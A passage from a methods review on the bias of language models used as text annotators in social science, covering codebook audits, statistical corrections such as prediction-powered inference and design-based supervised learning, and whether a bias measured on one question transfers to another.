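| | Diagnosis sample, original codebook | Unseen texts, original codebook | Unseen texts, revised codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive texts that the model found** | 41 of 50 | 67 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
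| **Other texts that it labelled descriptive** | 29 of 122 | about 48 of 221 | about 36 of 221 |
| **Net bias in the sample** | +11.6 points | +4.7 points | −1.6 points |
| **Approximate share in the full collection (true share 60.5%)** | 59% | 49% | 42% |

These estimates are rough. Sampling error alone is about 7 points in either direction for the diagnosis sample and 6 points for the unseen texts. The calculation also assumes that the other three labels occur in the same relative proportions in the full collection as in the samples, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

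Even so, the first step of the audit would have gone differently at the real prevalence. The screen flagged "descriptive" as over-assigned because its precision in the diagnosis sample was 59%, far below its recall of 82%. In the full collection its precision would be about 84%, and the screen would not have flagged it. The model probably under-assigns the label by about 11 points on the unseen texts. The revision made the model assign "descriptive" less often, which seems to repair the count in the sample but would widen the shortfall in the full collection to about 18 points.

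The diagnosis of the codebook still holds, because the two rules conflict however common the label is. The study is about statements of credit or blame, and the original codebook also led the model to label more than a fifth of them as merely descriptive. With the revised codebook, the model found 64 of 100 credit-sharing statements instead of 53. That is a good reason to prefer the revision for comparing how governments share credit, but not for estimating the overall share of descriptive statements.

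### Trying the revisions on a second model

A fault in the codebook should cause errors in other models too. Tai and Li repeated both audits with Gemma 4 31B, and Gemma and Llama often mislabelled the same Pakistani reports. Llama had labelled 15 "other" reports as assassinations. Gemma did so with nine, all among Llama's 15. If the errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about three.

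The revisions written for Llama also helped Gemma. On the unseen reports, Gemma's F1 rose by 0.052 for "other" and by 0.080 for "riot". This improvement is better evidence of a codebook defect than the overlap, since different models often share mistakes for reasons unrelated to the codebook.

The credit-claiming revisions did not carry over so well. The new rule on "must" and "should" brought Gemma no gain on the unseen statements. Gemma's main difficulty was with statements that credited both the speaker's country and the European Union, which it tended to label credit-claiming. Tai and Li therefore wrote another rule that made such joint credit count as credit-sharing, and tested it on both models:

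| Change in F1 from the joint-credit rule, unseen statements | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit-sharing** | +0.044 | −0.029 |
| **Credit-claiming** | +0.022 | −0.054 |
| **Average of all four labels** | +0.018 | −0.035 |

Llama applied the rule too broadly and began to label statements as sharing credit where the coders had not. Tai and Li conclude that some repairs suit only one model. That may be right, but the rule's effect depended as much on the texts as on the model. In the diagnosis sample, the same rule had raised Llama's average by 0.024 and lowered Gemma's by 0.030, the reverse of what happened on the unseen statements. Because the effects were small and changed direction between samples, a research team can't assume that a revision that helped someone else's model will help its own model on its own texts.

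The joint-credit rule is also hard to classify under the audit's own categories. The codebook had no instruction for labelling credit that a speaker shares with the European Union, so adding the rule arguably settled a substantive question instead of repairing a defect.

### Separating hard tasks from weak models

Some disagreements would remain with any model and any wording, because the texts are hard to classify. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how many. They use questions whose labels form a scale, such as how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. After the reference labels are settled, two new people label a small sample from the same instructions that the model receives. If $e_h$ is the new coders' error rate and $e_m$ the model's, the part of the model's error that comes from the task is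 taken to be

$$e_{\text{task}}=\frac{e_h}{e_h+e_m}\times e_m$$

and the rest is the model's own. They calculate this separately for labels that are one step off on the scale and for larger errors. Suppose that the new coders are wrong on 20% of the texts and the model on 30%. The task then accounts for 12 percentage points of the model's error and the model for 18.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four education datasets, using 150 texts from each. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 reduced the model's own part of the error, while the task's part changed by less than one point on every dataset. They take this as support for the method, but the formula would produce much the same pattern for almost any improvement in the model. If the model in the example cut its error rate from 30% to 20%, its own part would fall from 18 points to 10 and the task's part only from 12 to 10, regardless of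 which texts it stopped getting wrong.

The formula compares only how often the new coders and the model were wrong, so its result would be the same even if they had never been wrong on the same text. Counting the texts on which both chose the same wrong label, as Tai and Li did for their two models, would be more informative. The formula also ignores the direction of errors, so a model that always rates one step too high gets the same result as one that errs equally in both directions, although only the first biases the average rating.

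The second round of human labelling is still useful because it shows how far a careful person would depart from the reference labels. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had three research assistants recode the chat messages from three published experiments, and had three commercial language models code the same messages. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.750 between the models' combined labels and the new assistants' labels, and 0.682 between the new assistants' labels and the original ones. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they and the new assistants worked from the same instructions and the original coders did not.

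Most of the disagreements between the models and the assistants were over messages that the assistants also disagreed about, which suggests that the messages were ambiguous. Others arose because players had invented shorthand for ideas that came up often, which the assistants understood but the models systematically misread. When Baranski and colleagues explained the terms in the prompt, agreement on the worst category became substantial, so the models' apparent weakness was largely due to incomplete instructions.

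### When the people and the model share a vague concept

The research assistants exposed that gap because they knew something the prompt left out. The same is true of Hunter's trained coders, and perhaps of the people who coded the Pakistani reports. A missing rule produces a measured bias only if the human coders follow the rule anyway. If they don't know it either, their labels and the model's can match perfectly while both are wrong for the study's purpose.

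This is the main concern of Halterman and Keith, who compared the four definitions of a protest. They distinguish errors in applying a definition from errors in the definition itself. Human coders used to reveal errors in the definition by asking whether strikes count or how many people make a protest. A model instructed only to classify articles as protest or not will return a label for every article and no questions about the definition.

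Halterman and Keith show the consequences with simulated data. An analyst wants to know how peaceful protests affect the vote against a government. A peaceful protest raises that vote by 1 unit, and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violent events, but the incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so the experts and the model both count violent events as protests. The analyst has model labels for 10,000 texts and expert labels for 1,000 of them, and uses the expert labels to correct the estimate statistically. The correction works with the complete codebook, but with the incomplete one the estimate stays wrong even when the model makes almost no mistakes.

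The simulation's settings also determine how large the errors are:

| | Complete codebook | Incomplete codebook |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of texts that experts label "protest"** | 14.4% | 19.4% |
| **Share that an error-free model labels "protest"** | 14.4% | 19.4% |
| **Measured net bias** | 0 | 0 |
| **Estimated effect of a protest on the vote** | about +1.3 | about −0.5 |

The first effect is above 1 because the texts without a protest include violent events, which lower the vote in the comparison group. With the incomplete codebook, the protest share is 5 points too high and the effect has the wrong sign, yet a comparison with expert labels shows no bias. A correction can only move the model's labels towards the experts' labels, which contain the same mistake.

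Halterman and Keith propose two standards for judging whether a codebook is complete. It should cover every aspect that specialists consider relevant, and two experts who have only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The second standard would have exposed the problem with the credit-claiming codebook, but not the one in the simulation, where experts who all ignore violence agree on every text. Only someone who knows what the study is for would notice the omission.

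The argument applies to questions that have one right answer once the definition is complete. Careful readers may still disagree about whether a text uses emotive rhetoric, for example, however long the codebook becomes.

### Does revising the codebook change what is measured?

The codebook defines what a study measures. A critic could therefore object to the audit, because rewriting the definition until the model scores well replaces the researcher's concept with one that is easier for the model to label.

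In the Pakistani case, this objection is only partly right. Tai and Li changed the wording but kept the old human labels as the standard, so the higher F1 for "other" means that the model came closer to what the original coders had done. But the new wording also changed the written definition, and anyone who codes new reports by it will count fewer unexplained killings as assassinations than the old text allowed.

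A better score also doesn't prove that the model is following the new rule. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on news about political events. Their codebook distinguishes, for example, between announcing a hunger strike (a threat), carrying it out (a protest) and ending it (a concession). Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. But listing the same entries in reverse order changed 21.2% of the labels, while accuracy hardly moved (from 0.619 to 0.625). Those labels depended on something other than the content of the rules. Part of the gain from revising a codebook could likewise come from a change in the prompt's length or layout, though larger models may be less sensitive to this.

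The objection is stronger in the credit-claiming case. The revised rule led the model to withhold the "descriptive" label from more of the statements that the human coders had labelled descriptive. The coders may have overlooked credit-claiming that the clearer rule helps identify, or the model may be applying the new rule too broadly. The old labels can't settle this because the coders assigned them under the conflicting rules.

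People would have to apply both versions of the codebook, which Tai and Li recognise as a stronger test than the one they ran. Suppose a revision lowers the share of articles the model labels as protest from 14% to 10%, the share that human coders found with the old codebook. Two new groups of coders label the same random sample of articles, each using one version. If both groups report 10% and mostly pick the same articles, the revision has clarified the old concept and removed the model's bias. If the group with the new version reports 7%, the concept has become narrower. The model's share is still 3 points too high, and the new results are not comparable with the old ones.

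## Correcting results for a measured bias

Researchers who have measured a model's errors can correct their results without having people label the whole collection. They can use the model's error rates to estimate the true share of items with each label, or estimate the model's average error on a human-labelled sample and subtract it. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so neither removes a bias that the coders and the model share because the concept is vague.

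### Working back from the error rates

Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported share, $\hat{\pi}=\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f$, gives the true share $\pi$ in terms of the false positive rate $f$ and the false negative rate $m$:

$$\pi=\frac{\hat{\pi}-f}{1-f-m}$$

The annotator with both error rates at 10% reported 14% when the true share was 5%. The formula recovers the true figure: (0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%.

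The denominator is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that says yes equally often to texts with and without the label. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates:

$$SE(\pi)\approx\frac{\sqrt{(1-\pi)^2\,SE(f)^2+\pi^2\,SE(m)^2}}{1-f-m}$$

Suppose that researchers estimate both rates from 400 randomly drawn texts, 20 of which have the label, and that the collection is so large that chance barely affects the reported share:

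| Error rates | Reported share | Denominator | Corrected share, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% each** | 14% | 0.8 | 5% ± 3.7 points |
| **25% each** | 27.5% | 0.5 | 5% ± 8.5 points |
| **40% each** | 41% | 0.2 | 5% ± 24 points |

Denominators this small occur in practice. Mistral's error rates on hate speech in Kotte's audit give a denominator of 0.345, so misestimating the false positive rate by one percentage point would move the corrected share by about 1.7 points.

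The formula can also give impossible answers. If the first annotator in the table had reported 8%, the corrected share would be −2.5%. The formula assumes that the error rates from the sample hold in the full collection, so a negative result means either that this assumption is wrong or that chance has distorted the estimates.

In the table's first row, the 400 human labels alone would give 5% ± 2.1 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. So the formula is a poor choice when the coded texts are a random sample of the collection. It is useful when researchers can't estimate the true share from the coded sample alone, for example because they chose equal numbers of texts with and without the label.

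### Several labels

With more than two labels, the matrix of error rates $P$ takes the place of $f$ and $m$. The reported shares are $\hat{\pi}=P^\top\pi$, so the correction multiplies them by the inverse of the transposed matrix. For the invented consultation replies, where the model reported 42.5% support, 26% oppose and 31.5% neutral, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.27&-0.07&-0.07\\-0.07&1.36&-0.07\\-0.20&-0.29&1.14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.425\\0.260\\0.315\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.50\\0.30\\0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

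These are the true shares. The last row gives the correction for "neutral", which raises the reported neutral share by 14% to restore the neutral replies that the model labelled as something else. It then subtracts 20% of the reported support share and 29% of the reported oppose share, because the model labels many support and oppose replies "neutral".

If the model treats two labels almost alike, two rows of $P$ are nearly identical and its inverse contains very large numbers. Small mistakes in the error rates can then cause large changes in the corrected shares. Merging the two labels avoids this, if the study's question doesn't depend on the distinction.

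### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't divide by anything. The model labels every text, and people label a random sample. The researchers then subtract the model's average error on the sample from its average over the remaining texts. For a share, with $\hat{y}$ the model's label and $y$ the coder's, the estimate is

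$$\hat{\pi}_{PP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ texts that only the model labelled, and the second covers the $n$ coded texts. The second term is the net bias. The 95% interval combines the uncertainty in both:

$$\hat{\pi}_{PP}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\hat{y}-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\hat{y}}}{N}}$$

In the earlier sample of 400 texts, the model labelled 19.5% "yes" and the coder 15%, a difference of 4.5 points. If the model labels 20% of another 50,000 texts "yes", the corrected estimate is 20% − 4.5% = 15.5%. The variance of the errors is 0.103 and that of the model's labels is 0.16, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.103/400 + 0.16/50,000), or 3.2 points. The coder's labels alone would give 15% ± 3.5 points. The 50,000 model labels therefore narrow the interval about as much as 90 more human labels would.

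The method works for a model with any pattern of errors, but the researchers must choose the model and prompt without using the coded texts, as with any validation sample. The coded texts must also come from the same population as the rest, which a random draw guarantees, though Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases in which the two sets differ. They also point out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for a mean, under the name "difference estimator".

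A weak model can make the result less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels only as much weight as they deserve:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\lambda}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{y}_i\right)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight is approximately the slope from a regression of the coder's labels on the model's. In the example it is 0.57, and the estimate becomes 15.3% ± 2.7 points. These are the margins for this example and for the annotator with both error rates at 10%, each with 400 coded texts and 50,000 others:

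| Method | True share about 15% | True share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Working back from error rates** | ± 4.2 points | ± 3.7 points |
| **Human labels only** | ± 3.5 | ± 2.1 |
| **Prediction-powered inference** | ± 3.2 | ± 3.0 |
| **Prediction-powered inference, best weight** | ± 2.7 | ± 1.8 |

### Design-based supervised learning

Studies that compare groups need a corrected regression as well as a corrected share. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning (DSL) for this. It replaces each label with a corrected number:

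$$\tilde{y}_i=\hat{g}_i+\frac{R_i}{s_i}(y_i-\hat{g}_i)$$

A statistical model trained on coded texts predicts the coder's label, $\hat{g}_i$, from the language model's label and anything else known about the text. $R_i$ is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if not, and $s_i$ is the text's probability of being selected for coding. The researchers split the collection into parts and train the statistical model for each part on the coded texts in the others, so that no text's prediction comes from a model trained on that text.

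Suppose that people code 100 of 10,000 texts at random, so $s_i$ is 0.01. An uncoded text with a prediction of 0.8 keeps the value 0.8. If a coder finds that the label doesn't apply to a text with the same prediction, that text's value becomes 0.8 + 100 × (0 − 0.8) = −79.2. The coded text stands for 100 texts, so this value, though meaningless as a label for one text, offsets the likely errors on the others. The researchers then run their planned regression on the corrected values.

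DSL can also remove differential error, because it corrects each group's errors using coded texts from that group. In the earlier example, 20% of texts in both groups had the label, but the model assigned it to 20% of group A and 28% of group B. With 25,000 texts in each group, the model's labels give a difference of 8 points ± 0.7, although the true difference is zero. If people code 200 texts per group and happen to find exactly those error rates, subtracting each group's average error gives 0 ± 6.7 points. This removes the false difference, but the study could now easily miss a real difference of 5 points. Narrowing the margin to ± 3 points would take about 1,000 coded texts per group.

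Researchers must know each text's chance of selection, as with weighted samples, and every text's chance must be above zero. When these conditions hold, DSL's intervals are valid in large samples, however biased the model is. Older corrections based on error rates, which Egami and colleagues trace back to 1970, need further assumptions to give valid intervals.

Egami and colleagues simulated a regression that used a model's labels without correction. Even when the labels were 90% accurate, the 95% interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. On 18 real datasets, their correction method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), had little bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

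Software makes the calculations easy. Fang and colleagues list the Python package ppi_py for prediction-powered inference and the R package dsl for DSL. They also list the R package pspa, which can handle errors in both the outcome and the explanatory variables.

### How often the conclusions are wrong

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how model labels affect statistical conclusions. It used 18 models, ranging from ones with a billion parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies. With five to seven prompts per task, the models produced 13 million labels.

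Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind researchers might pose, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Each hypothesis split the texts into two groups, by a keyword or by a feature such as the author's sex. They ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong in any of three cases:

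- It found a significant difference where the human labels gave none (a false finding).
- It found no significant difference where the human labels gave one (a miss).
- It found a significant difference in the opposite direction (a reversal).

| Source of labels | False findings | Misses | Reversals | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
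| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| **Random labels** | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels, so the 31% is not the simple proportion of conclusions that were wrong. The human result is also an estimate. When its p-value is close to 0.05, a few changed labels can change the conclusion, and the rate of false findings approached 70% in this range. But many wrong conclusions remained when the p-value was far from 0.05.

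The most worrying result is that GPT-4o's labels produced false findings 26% of the time, compared with 8% for random labels. Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink differences and can't create them, so error rates must have differed between the groups in many of these tasks. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a significant difference, its estimate of the size was within 10% of the human one in only 2.7% of cases.

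The risk varied widely by task. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and exceeded 65% for some models on political ideology, factual accuracy and the framing of an issue. Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to see what predicted a wrong conclusion, and divided the variance it explained among the predictors:

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| **Whether there was a significant difference** | 57% |
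| **Task** | 21% |
| **Distance from the significance threshold** | 10% |
| **Labelling performance (F1)** | 8% |
| **Model** | 2.5% |
| **Type and detail of prompt** | about 0.1% |

This supports checking each question separately, but the regression explained only 15% of the total variance, so differences between tasks account for about 3% of the total. Wording may still matter despite the small figure for prompts, because a better prompt may raise F1, and the regression then counts the improvement under F1.

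Good scores on the usual checks gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion despite an F1 of 0.93. Agreement among the human coders didn't predict the risk, and models that passed the Alternative Annotator Test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

Researchers who want a particular result can usually get it by trying several models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination that produced a false finding. They could also hide 98% of the significant differences and reverse 68%. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false finding in about 70% of cases. They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

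Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as annotators or advised on their use. Of these, 85 recommended the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did not address validation. Only a handful mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false statistical conclusions.

### Twenty-one remedies

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using a small set of human labels to reduce the risk. They combined three ways of choosing texts for people to code with three ways of using the labels:

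- Analyse only the human labels.
- Use human labels where they exist and uncorrected model labels everywhere else.
- Combine both with a statistical correction, either DSL or a related method called confidence-driven inference.

The options that involved a model also came with three ways of picking it.

Mixing human and model labels without correction did little to reduce false findings, which stayed between 30% and 38%. Confidence-driven inference brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 coded texts, and DSL also reduced them substantially. However, correction raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Analysing 100 human labels alone gave about 10% false findings. With 1,000 human labels, analysing them alone gave the lowest overall risk of any approach, about 20%.

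How the texts were chosen for coding made little difference. Picking the model that did best on the coded texts lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

The errors that remained with human labels alone came from having fewer texts, since those labels were the reference. Adding the model's labels didn't help, although the best-weight method should do at least as well as human labels alone in large samples. One possible reason is that some datasets were small. Baumann and colleagues allowed the human-coded texts to make up as much as 70% of a dataset, so the model's labels could add little information. A study with 1,000 coded texts and a million others might benefit more. The comparison also used models from 2024 and 2025, and more accurate labels would make the corrected estimates more precise.

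### The case that correction is enough

In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, a set of slides from March 2025, Bisbee and Spirling are much less worried about misclassification. They argue that it will rarely overturn a study's conclusions and that researchers can correct most of the damage, so using a weaker model is often acceptable. This would allow social scientists to choose open models, which they can archive and rerun, over more accurate ones that a company may withdraw.

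They study a different use of the labels. In most of the work above, the label is the outcome. Bisbee and Spirling use it as the explanatory variable, as in a study of whether articles that report a protest attract more reader comments. Suppose that they do, by 10 comments on average, and that researchers use the protest model from earlier. Of the articles it labels "protest", 57.1% report one by the reference labels, as do 2.3% of the others. The measured difference is then

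$$10\times(0.571-0.023)=5.5$$

Labels from a model with 92% accuracy cut the estimated effect almost in half but leave its direction correct. Dividing the estimate by 0.548 recovers the effect of 10 comments. This correction works only if, among items with the same true label, the model's errors are unrelated to the number of comments. If the model mislabels riots as protests and riots attract many comments, the corrected effect will be too large.

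Bisbee and Spirling use a correction for regressions that also include other variables. It removed most of the bias in their simulations. They then tried it on two published tasks with models from GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards. In the first, models inferred politicians' parties from their tweets in 11 countries, and the correction worked well for an outcome designed to be unrelated to the errors. In the second, models missed at least a third of the offensive social media posts and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. Bisbee and Spirling warn that the correction could fail or exaggerate the effect when models make errors like these.

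They also say a "gold standard" sample is required, though they allow a leading model to supply it instead of people. This is risky because leading models can share errors with weaker ones. The work has since changed its emphasis. Nakamura and colleagues cite a February 2026 version with a new title about humans no longer being the gold standard, and mention it among methods for testing how sensitive a result is to non-random errors.

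### Newer models and published studies

Eddie Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu relabelled the data from 14 recent political science papers with 15 models. In a summary of the results, Yang (2025) reports that the regression estimates varied widely between models and often changed the original studies' conclusions. The models' labels agreed poorly with the original ones and only moderately with one another. Some of the original labels came from trained classifiers instead of people, so not every disagreement is a language model's mistake. Yang also reports that design-based supervised learning (DSL) reduced bias but needed 600 to 1,000 or more coded texts to be worth the loss of precision.

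Results from November 2026 show that the problem remains with newer models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ran the same regressions on three datasets with labels from several models, including GPT-5.5. With one dataset, they tested whether Republican members of the US Congress posted more uncivil tweets than Democrats. Across the three datasets, the choice of labels could reverse the sign of a coefficient. DSL brought the estimates closer to those from the human labels, but with wider intervals.

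Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recovered much of the lost precision by combining several open models before applying DSL. A majority vote would not always combine them well. All five of the best language-model setups were wrong on 298 of the tweets, about 10%. RoBERTa, a small, older model that the researchers had trained on human labels, was right on 182 of these, but the other five would have outvoted it. A stacked ensemble instead learns from coded texts how much weight to give each model.

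### Evidence and acceptable error

Nobody in this debate claims that researchers can correct a model's errors without some trusted labels. Several of the remaining disagreements are factual. Bisbee and Spirling's optimism depends on errors being mostly unrelated to what the study compares, and the high rate of false findings in Baumann and colleagues' tests is evidence against that. But those tests used the label as the outcome, so researchers would need to repeat them at the same scale with the label as an explanatory variable. Another factual disagreement is whether model labels add anything useful to 1,000 human labels, which probably depends on the model's accuracy and the size of the collection.

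Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Bisbee and Spirling describe the usual shrinkage of an effect as moderate. That is reasonable for a researcher who only needs the effect's direction, but not for a ministry deciding whether the effect is large enough to justify spending money. Baumann and colleagues' overall risk weights false findings and misses equally, but someone screening medical notes for drug reactions may prefer several false findings to one miss.

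The same choice underlies their advice to combine human labels with uncorrected model labels when misses matter most, even though doing so led to false findings at least 30% of the time. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) would reject this advice, because they hold in *Large Language Models* that researchers must collect validation data and model the errors. For projects that can't, they write that "our strong advice is: don't".

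Nakamura and colleagues object instead that these corrections assume every text has a correct label. Their ambiguity-aware bounds avoid that assumption, and they estimate the bounds for a whole collection with an adjustment much like DSL's. They use disagreement between models to guess which texts are ambiguous, and people check a random sample to correct the guesses. Where the bounds are wide, a narrower interval would depend on whose reading the researchers chose as the reference.

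## What a bias found on one question says about another

Correcting a model's bias on a question requires human labels for that question. Researchers often have labels only for another question, or for the same question asked about other texts, and hope the result still applies. For example, a team that found a model unbiased on protests may use it to count strikes without checking for bias again.

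### "It was unbiased on A, so it can be trusted on B"

Because net bias is $b=(1-\pi)f-\pi m$, the bias on question B is sure to match the bias on question A only if the error rates $f$ and $m$ and the prevalence $\pi$ are the same for both. Researchers can't observe these for B without human labels, so they usually argue that the model and prompt are the same, the texts are alike, and the model should handle both definitions equally well. These similarities are reasons to expect similar error rates, but they don't guarantee them.

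| Premise | Can researchers check it without new human labels? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model and prompt** | Yes, from their records | The result for A describes a different annotator |
| **Similar texts** | Partly, by comparing length, language, source and date | Error rates may change, as gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy did between news articles and tweets |
| **Equal fit between model and definition** | Partly, by asking the model to explain the definition or giving it invented test cases | The model over-assigns or under-assigns the label, depending on whose concept is broader |
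| **Similar prevalence** | Only from an outside source, or roughly from the model's counts if the error rates carry over | The balance of false positives and false negatives shifts |
| **Same error rates** | No | The bias can lie anywhere from $-m$ to $+f$, using B's own unknown rates |

The prompt is never quite the same on two questions, because each has its own label names and definition.

A finding of no net bias on one question may also fail to carry over to another. The model that labelled the ministry's letters had no net bias when 30% of them objected to the bill's cost, because it wrongly flagged 15% of the letters without the objection and missed 35% of those with it, and these errors cancelled out. If the same error rates applied to an objection found in 10% of letters, the model would flag 20%. A model with error rates of 1.5% and 3.5% would also have no net bias at 30%, but it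 would flag 11% on the new question. A team that wants to apply a result from one question to another therefore needs both error rates, not just the net bias.

Equal fit is the hardest premise to judge. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) warns that a model can agree with human coders without applying the definition, by relying on something that tends to occur alongside the concept. Suppose nearly every protest article in collection A mentions the police and few other articles do. A model that labels an article as a protest article whenever it mentions the police would score well there. In a collection of crime reports, the same model would wrongly label many articles as protest articles, and the results for A would not have revealed the problem.

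Some checks without human labels can show that a premise is false, but they can't establish that all the premises are true. If reversing the question moves the share by 10 points on B and not at all on A, the model is behaving differently on the two questions. Repeated runs give similar evidence. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text at least five times with some randomness. About 85% of the labels never changed, and these were considerably more accurate than the rest. Stable labels can still be wrong, but if only 60% were stable on a new question, it would be unwise to assume that the old error rates still apply.

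### "It was biased on A, so it will be biased on B"

An annotator that is biased on question A is usually biased on question B too, but only in the weak sense that few annotators have a net bias of exactly zero. Predicting the size of the bias on B requires the same premises as predicting that an annotator unbiased on A will be unbiased on B. Predicting only the direction requires less, but the label's prevalence on A and B must fall on the same side of the point where false positives and false negatives cancel out. If both error rates are 10%, that point is 50%, so the annotator over-assigns a label found in 5% of texts and under-assigns one found in 80%.

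Whether a bias carries over to another question also depends on its cause. A preference for answering "no" could affect any yes-or-no question with many doubtful texts. A model that counts strikes as protests will make the same mistake in other collections that contain strikes, but the mistake probably won't affect a question about an article's tone. Someone who knows only that the bias on A was +4 points can't tell which of these to expect without reading the errors. Kotte's small models over-assigned "hate speech" and under-assigned opposition to abortion, so a general warning that they label too much would have been wrong about the second.

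A bias found on one question is a good reason to check for the same mistake on another, but not to reject the model for the second question or adjust the results for that question in advance.

### Borrowed corrections

Adjusting B's results with A's error rates can do more harm than leaving them alone. Suppose that B has a true share of 15%, a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 30%. The model reports

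$$0.15\times0.70+0.85\times0.02=12.2\%$$

which is 2.8 points too low. On A, both error rates were 10%. Putting those into the correction formula gives

$$\frac{0.122-0.10}{1-0.10-0.10}=2.8\%$$

The "corrected" share is more than 12 points too low. Different combinations of error rates show where the damage comes from:

| Error rates used | False positive rate | False negative rate | Result (true share 15%) |
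|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | – | – | 12.2% |
| **B's own** | 2% | 30% | 15.0% |
| **A's** | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| **A's false positives, B's false negatives** | 10% | 30% | 3.7% |
| **B's false positives, A's false negatives** | 2% | 10% | 11.6% |

Most of the error comes from the false positive rate. The formula subtracts 10 points for false positives from a reported share that contains only 1.7 points of them. But even with the correct false positive rate, using A's false negative rate makes the estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

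The margin of error around the 2.8% reflects only how precisely the researchers know A's error rates, so a large validation sample for A, say 10,000 labelled texts, would make the wrong answer look almost exact.

The same borrowed correction would improve some other results. If B's error rates are equal in two groups, the model shrinks the difference between them to 68% of its true size, and dividing by A's denominator of 0.8 raises that to 85%. The false positive rate cancels out of the difference, so the mistake that made the share wrong doesn't affect it. Researchers without labels for B could try a range of plausible error rates and report how much the result changes, but they shouldn't present one borrowed pair of rates as a correction.

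### Predicting the next question

Several validated questions are better than one, because they show how much the bias varies. Suppose that a model's net biases on six questions were 8, −3, 15, 1, −10 and 4 points. The mean is 2.5 points, which might suggest a model with a slight tendency to over-assign labels. A prediction interval gives the range in which the bias on a seventh question should fall:

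$$\bar b\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}=2.5\pm2.57\times8.7\times\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{6}}=2.5\pm24$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $s$ is the standard deviation of their biases, and $t$ is the multiplier for a 95% interval with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The interval runs from about −22 to 27 points. It assumes that the seventh question is drawn from the same pool as the others and that biases in the pool follow a roughly bell-shaped curve.

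The interval for the mean is much narrower than the prediction interval, from about −7 to 12 points, and is easy to report by mistake. It describes the model's average bias over many questions, which is of little use to someone about to ask only one. Even with 100 validated questions and the same spread, the prediction interval would still extend about 17 points either side of the mean, because the bias differs between questions.

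A small sample from the new question is far more informative than a bias found on another question. If the model and a coder disagree on 10% of texts, a random sample of 50 texts gives an interval of roughly ±9 points around that rate.

Some of the variation in bias between questions may come from prevalence alone, since the same error rates produce different biases on rare and common labels. Researchers who want to use many questions to predict the bias on a new one should therefore collect the false positive and false negative rates for each question, predict those rates for the new question, and calculate the net bias for a range of plausible prevalences.

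### Partial pooling

Researchers can combine a small sample from the new question with what they know from earlier ones. This method, called partial pooling, pulls the new estimate $\hat b$ towards the average $\bar b$ of the other questions:

$$\tilde b=w\,\hat b+(1-w)\,\bar b,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

$SE$ is the standard error of the new estimate, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true biases across questions. The new sample gets most of the weight if it is large or if the biases differ a lot between questions.

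Suppose that 50 coded texts give a net bias of 12 points with a standard error of 4.5, and that the average on earlier questions was 2.5:

| | Weight on the new sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **New sample only** | 100% | 12 ± 8.8 points |
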